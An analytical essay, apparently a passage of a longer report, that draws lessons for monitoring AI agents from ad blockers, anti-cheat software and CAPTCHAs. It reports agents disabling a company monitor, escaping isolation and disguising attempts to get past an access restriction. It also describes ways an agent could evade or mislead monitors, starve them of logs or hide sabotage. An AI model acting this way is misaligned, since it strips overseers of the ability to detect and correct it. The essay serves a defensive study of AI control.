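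The study also found a danger in the privilege that was supposed to protect ad blockers. One of its attacks let a Facebook user post an image that made the ad blocker hide somebody else's post. The attack worked because the ad blocker had power over other people's posts that the user lacked. An earlier prototype created another risk by following links to check whether they led to a page about advertising. Other people could have used this to send requests from the reader's browser, and only an unrelated Facebook feature prevented it.

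None of this shows that publishers use such attacks. They have probably had little need to, because most ad blockers still depend on filter lists, the laborious method that visual detection was meant to replace. When the search company DuckDuckGo added YouTube ad blocking to its browser in 2026, it used lists from uBlock Origin, a popular open-source ad blocker. So the forecast about visual detection was too optimistic.

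### Google changes the rules for extensions

The other half of the forecast depended on who controls the browser. In 2019 Google announced Manifest V3, a new set of rules for Chrome extensions. Under the old rules, Manifest V2, an extension could examine each request as the browser made it and decide whether to cancel it. Under Manifest V3, the extension gives Chrome its blocking rules in advance, within limits on their number and complexity, and Chrome applies them. Google said that this would make Chrome faster and take a dangerous power away from malicious extensions. Both reasons are plausible, but Google also makes most of its money from advertising.

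In the same year, Chrome itself began filtering some ads for all users, using the standards of the Coalition for Better Ads, an industry body that Google helped found. According to Gamba and colleagues, neither consumer groups nor the volunteers who maintain filter lists had formal representation in the coalition. They also observe that Google did not need to ban any ad blocker, because changing what extensions could do had much the same effect. The measurements below suggest that this may overstate the effect, but the change did move decisions about blocking from the extension to the browser.

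Google phased out Manifest V2, the older type of Chrome extension, over more than four years. According to Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline*, the Chrome store stopped accepting new public Manifest V2 extensions in January 2022, Chrome disabled existing ones for all users in July 2025, and the store removed the last of them on August 31, 2026. Gangwar (2026), in *Chrome users are losing their best ad-blocker*, reported in June that Chrome had begun removing the workarounds some people used to keep old extensions running. Chrome users lost the full version of uBlock Origin in the phase-out. Keverenge (2026), in *Chrome's ad-blocking champion gets one last update before the curtain falls*, noted that people could still block ads in Chrome, though not in quite the same way.

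In *Privacy vs. Profit*, Lukic and Papadopoulos (2026) counted the ads and trackers blocked by the old and new versions of Adblock Plus, AdGuard, Stands and uBlock on a main sample of 114 websites. The new versions showed no statistically significant loss in blocking, and some blocked slightly more trackers. To check the automatic count, they counted the ads in 100 randomly chosen screenshots by hand. The two counts differed by more than one ad in only three screenshots.

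This is good evidence against the prediction that Manifest V3 would end ad blocking in Chrome. It is weaker evidence about sites that try to prevent ad blocking, because the main sample left them out. The loss of flexibility should matter most when a publisher changes its ads every day, because that puts more strain on an ad blocker. The study also measures only the effect of the limits Google chose. Under stricter limits, ad blockers would presumably have blocked fewer ads, and their developers would have had no technical means of refusing the limits.

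Readers can still switch browsers. Firefox kept the old interface, and uBlock Origin works fully there. Brave applies the same filter lists without an extension. To that extent, Storey and colleagues were right that some browser makers would serve readers who wanted to block ads. But Chrome shares its code, Chromium, with several competitors, including Microsoft Edge and Opera. These competitors can keep supporting the old extensions, but they would have to maintain code that Google has dropped. In August, Microsoft (2026) announced the next phase of Edge's move to Manifest V3. By then, 95 percent of the top older extensions in its store had switched.

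### YouTube's campaign

In YouTube's case, the publisher, Google, also makes Chrome, the most popular browser. In 2023 YouTube began preventing people who used ad blockers from watching more than a few videos. Late that year, Engadget's *Inside the 'arms race' between YouTube and ad blockers* reported that several of the most common ways of blocking ads no longer worked on the site. Krzysztof Modras of Ghostery, which makes an ad blocker, told Engadget that filter lists now needed updating at least once a day. Inserting small scripts that change how the page behaves still worked best.

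In October 2023 people installed and uninstalled Ghostery at three to five times the usual rate, apparently because they were trying one ad blocker after another and dropping each when it failed. The developers of uBlock Origin kept it working most of the time, with short gaps after YouTube changed its detection scripts. Andrey Meshkov, the chief technology officer of AdGuard, said that a campaign like YouTube's needs a dedicated team, which only a handful of companies can afford. Ghostery and AdGuard both sell ad blockers and have an interest in how the contest looks, but it is hard to see why either would exaggerate the number of customers who were leaving.

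In June 2024 the developer of SponsorBlock, an extension that skips promotional segments, reported that YouTube was testing a system in which its server joined ads and video into a single stream before sending it. Normally the browser fetches ads separately, so an ad blocker can stop them and let the video through. TechRadar's *YouTube could soon make it impossible to use ad blockers* explained that ad blockers which stop separately fetched ads do not work against ads joined to the video. When Gizmodo asked about the test, Google said that it was improving the delivery of videos and ads, and that people with ad blockers might have a worse viewing experience.

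An ad inside the stream is still recognisable to a person, as the law requires, and a program might learn to recognise it too. But if the server controls when the next part of the video is sent, an ad blocker can cover the ad but cannot make the video arrive sooner. The browser's privilege over the page doesn't help, because the timing is set on Google's computer. Ads in chatbots could be even harder to separate out, since the company's model can write the ad into the answer itself. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (2026) warns that detectors for such ads rely on text patterns that an advertiser could change by using a different style or model.

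It is unclear how widely YouTube uses joined streams today, but they have not ended ad blocking on the site. In July 2026 DuckDuckGo announced that its browser blocks most YouTube ads, by default for most users on iPhones, Windows and Macs. Brave and Opera already had similar features, according to MacRumors' *DuckDuckGo Browser Now Blocks YouTube Ads on iPhone and Mac* (2026). Videos may take longer to start. The browser also checks whether YouTube is displaying messages about ad blockers, so that DuckDuckGo finds out when its blocking has failed. In November the Swedish site Adblock (2026) reported that YouTube's help page still warned people with ad blockers that YouTube might stop their videos.

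Ad blockers are weaker outside the browser. DuckDuckGo's feature does not work in YouTube's own app, according to Gizchina's *This Browser Now Blocks YouTube Ads for Free* (2026), and a phone may open YouTube links in that app unless the user prevents it. Users cannot add extensions to an app, and the publisher writes all of its code. Some phone ad blockers filter the device's internet traffic instead, but Tramèr and colleagues note that apps can refuse connections that pass through such a filter. Ads should be at least as hard to block on televisions, where viewers mostly watch through apps and cannot easily change the software.

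Ad blocking has not stopped YouTube from growing. TechRadar's *YouTube Premium celebrates a record 150 million subscribers* reported in October 2026 that YouTube's paid video and music services had 150 million subscribers, up from 125 million in March 2025. Its advertising revenue for the quarter was over $11.2 billion, up from $10.3 billion a year earlier. The campaign against ad blockers may have had little to do with either increase.

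### Control and cleverness

Storey and colleagues were right about people willing to choose their browser, who can still block most ads nine years later. Nobody has found a way for a web page to switch off a blocking extension, which runs with higher privileges than the page. The forecast was less accurate for everyone else. Chrome users can block only what Google's rules permit, and users of YouTube's app can block less.

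Clever techniques did matter within those limits. Inserted scripts kept ad blockers working on YouTube when older methods had failed, and Facebook's disguises defeated an ad blocker that had full control of the page. But Google's decisions about what extensions may do and where to insert ads, which needed no great ingenuity, had more influence on what most people see than the ingenious prototypes of 2017 and the attacks of 2018. Google could make both decisions because it owned the browser and the server. 404 Media's *YouTube's 'War' on Adblockers Shows How Google Controls the Internet* made a similar point, adding Google's control of the advertising market and the extension store.

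AI may weaken Google's control over the browser. Gamba and colleagues ask whether an ordinary person could soon tell an AI agent to build and maintain a personal browser that blocks ads. If that became cheap, Google's rules for Chrome would matter much less, but Google would still control what YouTube's servers send.

### The developer as owner

A publisher that wants to detect ad blockers has to run its script on the reader's machine. An AI developer that monitors its own agents usually owns the machine, the logs and the model, so it can give the monitor a higher privilege level than the agent. Storey and colleagues' argument then applies in the developer's favour. The agent may get misconduct past the monitor, but it cannot switch the monitor off.

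Control of the machine gives an AI developer a large advantage, partly because the developer can keep logs. An ad blocker has one chance to catch an ad before the reader sees it. If the agent cannot alter the logs, a developer who learns of a new trick can search months of old sessions for it, including sessions that the monitor passed at the time. The developer can also withhold something the agent needs, such as access to a tool or the computing power to continue, as YouTube's servers do with ad blockers.

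But higher privilege doesn't make a monitor better at telling good behaviour from bad. Adblock Plus could read and rewrite everything on Facebook's pages, and it still failed to find the ads. A monitor would have the same problem with an agent that disguises misconduct as routine work. The developer's main advantage here is secrecy, since Tramèr and colleagues' attacks relied on being able to study the detector.

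Misdirected privilege is also a danger for agent monitors. Monitors have to read material that agents write, and newer monitors can pause a session. If an agent could mislead a monitor into raising alarms about other sessions, it could interrupt work that it had no permission to touch, or hide real alarms about itself among false ones. There is a case for giving few powers to the component that reads an agent's output, and leaving decisions to a component that the output does not reach.

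Developers could also compare monitors by upkeep. A monitor that looks for known tricks needs more work with every new trick, much as EasyList does with every new website. A monitor that watches the points where an agent can affect the outside world, such as network connections and changes to shared files, needs more work only when the developer adds another such point, so the developer can control the workload. But this second kind will miss misconduct that stays inside permitted channels, so a developer would probably want both.

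### When ownership is not enough

The owner of a machine does not always have higher privileges than the software running on it. A coding agent often runs with the permissions of the employee who started it, because it needs them to do its job. If the program that records its actions has the same permissions, the agent can interfere with the recording. Rao's report that OpenAI's agents had switched off one of the company's monitors suggests that this can happen in practice. According to the privilege argument, that should have been impossible, so the agents presumably had access to the monitor or something it depended on.

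Privilege levels also hold only as long as the software that enforces them is secure. Storey and colleagues could assume it was, because large publishers are not going to break into their readers' browsers. Tramèr and colleagues likewise assumed that publishers obey the rules on advertising and avoid harming users. An AI agent may not have similar reasons for restraint. A monitor running on the same machine as agents like those that escaped their isolation at OpenAI and reached Hugging Face would be at risk.

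Agents that maintain the developer's own infrastructure pose a subtler problem, and Chrome is the best precedent for it. For years ad blockers had more privilege than any web page, but they lost some of their abilities when Google changed the browser interface they relied on, for reasons that sounded sensible. An agent that maintains a company's logging system, or the code that passes records to a monitor, has some of the power Google had over ad blockers. It could leave the monitor running but reduce the records it receives. Even a well-meant change to save storage could have this effect. Unlike a Chrome user, the developer can reject the change, but only if someone reviews it and understands what the monitor will lose.

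This seems to me the weakest point for developers who let agents do much of their engineering. They should be able to test it by planting a harmless, known violation after each change to the infrastructure and checking that the alarm still reaches a person.

A developer has only partial control over an agent that runs on a customer's machine. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can see the model's inputs and outputs and can stop responding to requests. It may not see what the agent's commands did or what other programs on the machine changed. The customer can alter the software around the agent, give it wider permissions than the developer advised, or object to detailed logging on privacy grounds. YouTube is in a similar position with viewers who use Firefox, where it has reduced ad blocking without ending it. If the developer publishes the model's weights, it also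 loses the control it had through its servers, because customers can run the model themselves and remove any monitoring that came with it.

A customer who wants to monitor the agent directly faces a different problem, closer to that of an ad blocker in Chrome. The customer owns the machine but depends on the developer for access to the agent's reasoning and a reliable record of its actions, and the developer can change what it provides. Gamba and colleagues describe how companies are settling such questions for the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Platform companies make the decisions on its governing board, and organisations of users have no formal standing there. The standard is still young, so customers who will need to monitor their agents closely have a better chance of getting the access they need now than after everyone has built on the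 present design.

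## Anti-cheat software and the price of evasion

A game company has to protect its software on a computer that belongs to the cheater. Shooter games must react within a fraction of a second, so much of the game runs on the player's machine, whose memory holds data the player isn't supposed to see yet. A wallhack reads the positions of hidden opponents from that data and shows them on the screen. An aimbot aims the gun for the player. Early aimbots snapped to the target, which other players could see, but Collins and colleagues report that most now imitate the way a person aims. Sellers usually bundle wallhacks and aimbots in one subscription.

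### Why anti-cheat software moved into the kernel

The first anti-cheat programs were ordinary applications. They checked the game's files for changes, looked for tools that programmers use to take software apart, and scanned the list of other running programs. They had no more privileges than the cheats, so a cheat could hide from them or interfere with them. In the mid-2000s, companies began moving anti-cheat software into the kernel, where it can inspect every ordinary program on the machine.

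Windows loads code into the kernel only if Microsoft has signed it, and Microsoft signs anti-cheat software but not cheats. Anti-cheat software therefore has a higher privilege level than the cheater on the cheater's own computer. Collins and colleagues think this should defeat cheats if Windows enforced the rule perfectly and the game had no flaws of its own. In practice, cheat developers commonly get into the kernel through flaws in other companies' signed drivers, according to the University of Birmingham.

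Most anti-cheat programs start when the game does, so they can miss whatever happened on the machine earlier. Vanguard, which Riot Games uses for its shooter Valorant, starts with Windows and runs whether or not anyone is playing.

### A market with public prices

Cheat sellers advertise openly, take credit cards and publish customer reviews. Collins and colleagues found 80 such websites, mostly hosted in Europe and North America, and saw no evidence of scams or malware on the popular ones. They estimated that the sites together have 30,000 to 174,000 customers a month and take in $12.8 to $73.2 million a year. These estimates are based on each site's traffic, its average price and the share of visitors who buy something at a typical online shop, between 0.7 and 4 percent.

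The range is wide because nobody knows what share of visitors to a cheat site buy. One check suggests the estimate may be low. A payment company's records in a lawsuit showed that one seller sold 5,848 cheats for the game Destiny 2 in 19 months, but the method used for the estimate would have put that figure at 3,699 at most. The total also leaves out Asian sites, private forums and free cheats.

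To measure how strong the defences were, the researchers then wrote 14 small tests, each reproducing one building block of a cheat, such as a change to a game file. They ran the tests on 11 shooters in late 2023 and ranked the games by what their anti-cheat software stopped or noticed and how severely it responded. They took prices from 21 of the sites and followed the status pages of nine sites for 37 days to measure uptime, the share of the time that a cheat was working.

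| Game | Anti-cheat runs in | Rank in the tests | Mean uptime of cheats | Cheats followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valorant | kernel, from start-up | 1 | 50% | 17 |
| Fortnite | kernel | 2 | 70% | 29 |
| Battlefield 2042 | kernel | 3 | 88% | 9 |
| Rainbow Six Siege | kernel | 4 | 83% | 16 |
| The Finals | kernel | 5 | 83% | 17 |
| Overwatch 2 | user mode | 6 | 74% | 10 |
| Apex Legends | kernel | 7 | 77% | 25 |
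| Call of Duty: Warzone | kernel | 8 | 72% | 15 |
| Counter-Strike 2 | user mode | 9 (tied) | 86% | 11 |
| Team Fortress 2 | user mode | 9 (tied) | 100% | 1 |
| Battlefield 1 | user mode | 11 | 98% | 3 |

Cheats for the 11 games cost $10 to $240 a month. Games with stronger defences tended to have more expensive cheats (the correlation between strength and average price was 0.948, where 1 would be a perfect match). Their cheats also tended to be out of service more often (the correlation between strength and uptime was -0.765). A game's popularity had almost no relation to the price of its cheats.

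Game updates could also disable cheats quickly. After a small patch to The Finals, half of the cheats under observation for that game went offline within a day. A larger update a few days later took five cheats offline for two to seven days before they came back.

The correlation with price is strong, but the sample is only 11 games. The usual confidence interval runs from about 0.81 to 0.99 for price and from about -0.94 to -0.31 for uptime. The uptime result depends heavily on the games at the top and bottom of the table. Among the six in the middle, cheats for the better-defended games tended to have higher uptime, against the overall trend. The figures come from the sellers' own status pages, which are partly advertising.

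The correlation also can't establish that strong defences cause high prices. When players care intensely about their ranking, they may pay more for cheats, and the game's makers may have more reason to invest in defence. Collins and colleagues checked the game's popularity and age, but had no measure of how much players had at stake. Their explanation is still the simpler one, since a cheat that is harder to build should cost more.

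The tests covered only software on the player's machine, not detection on the company's servers, which can look for inhuman play. They also could not trigger anti-cheat software that recognises only known cheats. Battlefield 1 relies mostly on server-side detection, so its last place doesn't mean it had no defence.

Overwatch 2 is an exception because its anti-cheat software ranked sixth without running in the kernel, and cheats for it were expensive. The game banned players for lighter offences than other games did and required a new phone number for each new account, so getting caught was a bigger setback. Warzone's software does run in the kernel, but it detected none of the tests that operated at that level. Kernel access evidently helps, but only if the company uses it well.

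A customer of any one Valorant seller could expect the cheat to work about half the time. But at least one Valorant cheat was listed as working for the whole 37 days, so a player willing to search for the right seller and pay could keep cheating throughout. The same was true of every other game except Rainbow Six Siege.

### What the companies report

Game companies can see how much cheating there is and what it costs, but outsiders have to take their figures on trust. Koskinas, a member of Riot's Vanguard team, wrote in *Vanguard hits new 'Bans-Per-Second' record* in January 2025 that, by Riot's count, less than 1 percent of ranked Valorant matches worldwide had a cheater in them. The share had just been higher, and briefly reached 10 percent in Brazil, because Riot releases no updates over its winter holiday. In 2024 the median cheater finished six games before being banned.

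Electronic Arts (EA) publishes a similar figure for Battlefield 6, the share of matches harmed by at least one confirmed or suspected cheater. It was about 2 percent in launch week in October 2025, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Only 2% of Battlefield 6 matches during launch week were affected*. EA (2026) reported a peak of 5.01 percent in mid-February and a fall to 2.30 percent ten days later, after it had added new ways of detecting cheats. Cheat developers then responded, and by April EA put the rate at 4.95 percent. *Battlefield 6 Javelin Anti-Cheat Blocked 439,945 Cheat Attempts in September* (Kicevski, 2026) gives a rate of 3.41 percent at the end of September. In the same report, EA counted 111 cheat products, sellers and communities and classed 96 percent of them as disrupted in some way, so a good deal of cheating can continue despite widespread disruption.

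Riot's and EA's rates are not directly comparable. A Valorant match has ten players and some Battlefield 6 matches have 64, so the same proportion of cheaters would spoil many more Battlefield matches.

EA's rate can also change when the amount of cheating doesn't. EA's explanation of the January figures, *Battlefield 6* (2026), attributes part of that month's rise to better detection of six "stealth" cheats, whose developers limit the advantage the cheats give so that other players won't complain. In August, EA found that the rate had been inflated by players reporting honest opponents who were very good, especially in vehicles. *Battlefield 6's July Anti-Cheat Rate Peaked at 5.74%* (Kicevski, 2026) reports that a new definition cut the figure for the end of June from 6.59 to 4.62 percent.

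PC Gamer's *Battlefield 6 explains how its Javelin anticheat system works* addresses players' question about how EA can count the cheaters it fails to catch. EA includes suspected cheaters in its count, but this still leaves out those whom nobody suspects. AI developers have the same problem with misconduct that their monitors miss. They could at least publish an estimate that includes suspected cases. A rising number of incidents would not necessarily mean worse behaviour, because the monitor may have improved.

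Ban totals are even harder to interpret. Apex Legends, one of the games in the Birmingham study, switched to EA's anti-cheat software on September 29, 2026. Two months later its studio, Respawn, said it was banning 51 percent more cheaters than before, according to Kicevski (2026), in *Apex Legends' Javelin Anti-Cheat Bans 51% More Cheaters and Speeds Up Enforcement*. Some of the early bans were easy. More people than Respawn expected had kept using cheats built for the old system, according to 2game.info's *Apex LegendsのBANが新アンチチートで51%増 処分の遅れも認める* (2026).

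Respawn also reversed about 1,000 mistaken bans. If the early pace of 4,000 bans a day had continued, that would be less than half a percent of all bans, though this includes only the mistakes Respawn found. Some cheaters the software had identified stayed in matches for up to four hours because the system that issued bans was slower than the one that detected cheating.

### Suing the sellers

Companies would need technical defences less if courts could shut cheat sellers down. South Korea and China have laws against cheat software, but in most countries selling it is not a crime, so companies have to bring civil cases. Collins and colleagues describe how Blizzard, the maker of Overwatch, lost a copyright case in Germany against the cheat seller Bossland. Blizzard then won $8 million in the United States when Bossland did not defend itself, and Bossland closed.

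Judgments have not always had that effect. In May 2024 Activision, the publisher of Call of Duty, won $14.5 million against EngineOwning, whose operators had stopped taking part in the case. EngineOwning was still selling cheats at the time, according to TorrentFreak's *Activision Wins $14.5m Judgment After EngineOwning Cheat Makers Bailed Out*. The Birmingham researchers' method would put its revenue at $0.6 to $3.4 million a year, so the award would be ruinous if Activision could collect it. In *EngineOwning*, heise online doubted that the court's orders could be enforced. The court had ruled against the cheats because they circumvented the games' protections. Collins and colleagues had found no earlier case in which that type of claim succeeded.

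Bungie, the maker of Destiny 2, did better against AimJunkies. In 2024 it won the first jury verdict that held a cheat maker liable for copyright infringement. The jury awarded only $63,210, but an arbitrator had separately awarded Bungie almost $4.4 million. AimJunkies dropped its appeal in 2025 and its website went offline, as TorrentFreak's *Bungie's Copyright Battle Against Cheat Seller AimJunkies Ends with Final Capitulation* reported.

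In Europe, the law has moved in the sellers' favour. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-159/23* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the EU directive on software copyright does not let Sony prohibit software that changes a PlayStation game's temporary data in memory but not its code. Germany's Federal Court of Justice followed that ruling in July 2025, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *German Federal Court of Justice decision in Sony v Datel* (2025). Lawsuits make selling cheats riskier, but a company that relied on them would have to win in many countries and then collect the damages.

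### The objections to kernel software

Many players dislike giving a game company's software the highest level of access to their computer. When Riot introduced Vanguard, they objected that it ran even when they weren't playing. Riot made it more visible and easier to disable, but players must still run it to play Valorant, according to PC Gamer's *Valorant cheating 'at an all-time low'*. Companies also keep the workings of this software secret to avoid helping cheat developers, so players cannot check what it collects.

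PC Gamer's *According to experts on kernel level anticheat, two things are abundantly clear* describes several things that have gone wrong with anti-cheat software. A Destiny player lost an account because of a cheat tool installed for a different, single-player game. Street Fighter V's anti-cheat software left a security hole in its users' machines. In 2022 a ransomware developer used Genshin Impact's anti-cheat software to turn off antivirus programs. A bug can be serious even if nobody exploits it, because an error in the kernel crashes the whole computer.

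Anti-cheat developers reply that abusing their access would destroy their business. They also argue that kernel access matters less than people think. Paul Chamberlain, an engineer who has worked on anti-cheat software, says that any program you install can do whatever you can do, including use your webcam.

That is a good answer to the worry about privacy, since an ordinary game can already read a player's documents, but it is weaker on security. Software in the kernel can switch off the programs that protect the rest of the machine, which is why the ransomware developer wanted it. Some players accept this risk and play Counter-Strike 2 on FACEIT, a separate platform that requires kernel software, because they expect fewer cheaters there.

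Companies that monitor AI agents face a similar tradeoff with their own staff. A monitor with enough access to catch a capable agent also reads much of the employees' work, and anyone who took control of the monitor would have the same access.

### What would an AI agent pay?

Riot says it aims to make cheating as inconvenient and expensive as it can. This works because players differ in how much they want to cheat. Stronger defences make a cheat harder to build, so the seller charges more and the less determined customers give up. Those who remain may be very determined. Koskinas says some spend thousands of dollars on accounts and hardware.

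An AI agent does not buy cheats, so higher prices cannot deter it. Evasion still takes work, but the model does that work itself. A more capable model may find it easy, whereas skilled cheat developers do not become much cheaper every few months. An AI developer that has shown evasion to be difficult for one model therefore still has to test the next one.

For an AI agent, the closest counterpart to the price of a cheat is lost performance. Makers of stealth cheats had to give customers a smaller advantage to avoid detection, and a monitor can force the same trade on an agent. Suppose an agent is sabotaging a software project by introducing bugs. If the monitor flags any bug that looks deliberate, and any agent that makes far more mistakes than usual, an undetected saboteur can do little more damage than a careless engineer. This limit holds whatever the agent wants or fears. A developer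 can measure the limit by instructing a model to attempt sabotage in a test and comparing how much it achieves with and without the monitor.

But some harm takes only a small action. An agent can read a password with one short command, so having to stay inconspicuous barely limits it. Forcing misconduct to be slow and subtle protects a company best when the damage builds up gradually.

The risk of being caught is a less reliable deterrent, because it works only on an agent that takes the risk into account. Much of the misconduct that companies have reported came from agents that went too far in trying to finish a task, and there is little reason to think they considered the risk. An agent that does consider it might behave better, or it might hide what it does. Aimbots became subtler when detection improved. The OpenAI agent that met an "Access is denied" error disguised some of its attempts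 to get around the restriction.

Retraining a model or withdrawing it from use is the closest equivalent to a ban. It is much more powerful in one respect, because every copy of a model has the same weights, so a developer that catches one copy can change or withdraw them all. A banned Valorant player can make a new account for free. But the threat of retraining or withdrawal may not deter the model. An agent with no aims beyond its current task loses nothing if its developer retrains the model next month. An agent that wants to keep its present aims has a reason to behave, but it has just as much reason to avoid being noticed.

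Riot's experience also suggests that a penalty can be too certain. Some cheaters concluded that they would be banned within a few games whatever they did, so they stopped hiding and cheated as hard as they could until the ban came. A model that expected to be withdrawn regardless of its conduct would likewise have nothing to lose by misbehaving. Nobody has shown that current models reason this way, but it would be prudent to make the consequences depend on what an agent does.

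Retraining can be useful even if it deters nothing, because it may remove the fault, although it may also teach the model to hide it. The greater difficulty is that a company that withdraws an AI model interrupts its customers' work and its own, so it has a motive to decide that an incident was minor. Riot, by contrast, loses almost nothing when it bans one player of a free game. OpenAI did pause internal use of its long-running model, but a model with paying customers would be harder to pause.

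### How many failures are tolerable?

Koskinas described the usual level of cheating in Valorant as "optimal", partly as a joke, and told players that they would inevitably meet a cheater. This is tolerable in a game because one spoiled match does little harm, and a cheater who plays for six games, or even four hours, before being banned is only a nuisance. Riot can even undo some of the harm. In 2025 it announced that, once it bans a cheater, it would give back the ranking points that players lost in the affected matches.

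The same performance could be disastrous in an AI company. Suppose agents make 100 serious attempts at some kind of misconduct in a year, and monitoring stops 99 percent of them. On average one succeeds, and the chance that at least one does is 63 percent. That is an excellent result if the agents were trying to delete tests they had been told to keep, but a terrible one if they were trying to break into another company's systems or copy out the model's weights.

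The monitoring would have to stop about 99.99 percent of attempts to bring the chance that at least one succeeds below 1 percent. No published figure for a monitor is close to that. A developer whose monitor was that good would still struggle to prove it. Being 95 percent confident would take about 30,000 simulated attacks without a miss, and those attacks would have to be as good as the real ones.

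Making evasion harder is a reasonable aim for misconduct that a company can tolerate occasionally. For the rest, the company needs to make the action impossible, or at least stop it before it takes effect. It can also make some failures tolerable by undoing the harm, as Riot did when it gave back ranking points. A company with good backups loses only an afternoon when an agent deletes a database, but backups don't help once somebody else has a copy of the model's weights.

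## CAPTCHAs and tests that machines were supposed to fail

A cheat developer can usually get past anti-cheat software by putting in more work, but the inventors of the CAPTCHA wanted a test that programs could pass only after a scientific advance. A 1999 online poll had shown why websites might need such a test. The technology site Slashdot asked readers to name the best graduate school in computer science, and students at Carnegie Mellon and MIT wrote programs to vote for their own schools. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while every other school had fewer than 1,000.

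### A test built on an unsolved problem

The theory came in 2003 with *CAPTCHA*, by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, who borrowed a method from cryptography. Cryptographers seldom prove that nobody can break a code. They show that anyone who broke it could also solve a mathematical problem that has defeated the experts, such as factoring very large numbers. Von Ahn and colleagues used a problem from artificial intelligence instead. By their definition, a CAPTCHA meets two conditions:

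- A large enough share of people (α) pass it with a probability above some level β.
- Anyone with a program that passes more often than a lower level η could use that program to solve a hard AI problem.

"Hard" means only that no current program solves the problem and that AI researchers agree a solution would be difficult to find. Nobody could prove that the problem is beyond every program, because the human brain solves it, and von Ahn and colleagues counted the brain as a program. The definition also requires the designer to publish how the test works. The designer may hide only the random numbers used to generate each puzzle.

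In theory, even a small gap between the success rates of people and programs is enough to tell them apart. If the best program passes 10 percent of the time, a website can require two passes in a row and cut that to 1 percent. People also make mistakes, so for narrower gaps the website needs a longer series with some mistakes allowed. The length grows with 1/(β − η)², where β is the success rate of people and η that of programs, so halving the gap makes the series about four times as long. Suppose people solve 90 percent of puzzles and programs solve 50 percent. A series of 13 puzzles that requires at least ten correct answers would admit 97 percent of people and 5 percent of programs, but it would also drive most visitors away.

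Von Ahn and colleagues admitted that many AI researchers expected programs to solve every hard problem eventually. They thought websites could cope, because a site could switch to another problem once a program solved the current one, and the program wouldn't affect sessions that had already ended. A secret message is more vulnerable because someone can store it and break the code years later.

### Distorted text, image grids and risk scores

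The first CAPTCHAs showed distorted letters, and they worked for roughly a decade on the best-defended sites. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, tested a program written to read reCAPTCHA's words. It solved 30 percent of puzzles from early 2008 and 18 percent of those from late 2009, while people solved 75 to 90 percent. Weeks after the program became public, reCAPTCHA changed its puzzles again. By 2014, automated tools could read distorted text with more than 99 percent accuracy.

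Google then turned to image grids, in which a visitor selects every square that contains, for example, a traffic light. Researchers broke these faster. Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis solved about 71 percent of them automatically in 2016. At that rate, a bot gets through within two attempts 92 percent of the time, if the attempts are independent. Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer solved 100 percent in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024).

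By then the puzzle was often only a fallback. In the version of reCAPTCHA that most people know, the visitor ticks a box while Google analyses their behaviour, and an image puzzle appears only if the result looks doubtful. A later version shows no puzzle and gives the website a risk score. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka et al., 2023) found reCAPTCHA on 68 of 200 popular websites, far more than any other type. In *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a 13-month study of more than 3,600 real users, participants found the checkbox easy and the images annoying. A risk score depends on how ordinary the visitor looks, so it no longer matters whether a machine could solve the puzzle.

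### People against bots

Searles and colleagues had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs of the kinds then in use and compared the results with the best automated attacks in earlier papers.

| Type | People: seconds | People: accuracy | Bots: seconds | Bots: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA images | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| hCaptcha images | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
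| Geetest slider | 28–30 | not available | 5.3 | 96% |
| reCAPTCHA checkbox | 3–5 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |

Wherever both figures exist, the bots were at least as accurate as people and usually faster, but the comparison is rough. The bot figures come from several papers with different conditions, and some of the puzzles may have changed since. For distorted text, people's "accuracy" is how often they agreed with each other, which is considerably higher if capitalization is ignored. The checkbox figures for people match the share whom Google let through without an image puzzle, so they are a poor measure of people's ability to tick the box.

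Making the puzzles harder would not have restored the gap. When Searles and colleagues switched hCaptcha from its easy to its difficult setting, people's accuracy fell from 81 to 71 percent. In a follow-up study, 174 of 574 participants gave up before finishing, even though they were being paid. Those who met the puzzles while filling in account forms were more than twice as likely to leave as those who had agreed to solve CAPTCHAs.

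### Renting the missing ability

Evaders were using people to solve CAPTCHAs long before programs could. A customer's software sends the puzzle to a solving service, a worker types the answer, and the software carries on. The puzzle works as designed, since a human solved it, but the website still lets in a bot.

Motoyama and colleagues bought solutions from eight such services in 2009 and 2010, at prices from $1 to $20 per 1,000 puzzles. Most services got 86 to 89 percent of their answers right, and the median response time across all eight was 14 seconds. Competition had driven wages down from as much as $10 per 1,000 in 2007 to around $0.75 in 2010, as recruiters moved from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. Prices had barely changed by 2020, when F5, a security company, put them at $1 to $3 per 1,000, with about $0.40 going to the worker.

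Automated solving stayed a niche business for so long because human labour was cheap. Suppose a program costs $10,000 to write and solves 30 percent of puzzles. If labour costs $0.50 per 1,000 solutions, the program has to make 65 million attempts before it becomes cheaper than labour, and the website will probably have changed its puzzles by then. The owner of one solving service, who had tried automation, told Motoyama and colleagues that it was "a big waste of time."

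Help can let an evader pass a test that it fails alone. A developer who finds that an AI agent can't do something dangerous should therefore repeat the test with the tools and access to other models that the agent will have when deployed.

### The benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, machines still seemed bad at solving modern CAPTCHAs. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) gave AI agents a browser and a varied set of CAPTCHAs. People solved 93.3 percent of them, while the best agent, built on OpenAI's o3, solved 40 percent. No other agent solved more than 25 percent.

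By the end of the year, models did well on some kinds of CAPTCHA and poorly on others. *COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 378 puzzles drawn mostly from the same collection. GPT-5 solved about 60 percent, though it only had to supply answers, not operate a browser. The models did well on 11 of the 18 puzzle types, mainly those that involve recognising something. On six others, which called for precise positions, counting or a correct order, they averaged below 20 percent. Wang and colleagues then redesigned one of the easy puzzles to resemble the hard ones, and the success rate of leading models fell from over 95 percent to zero.

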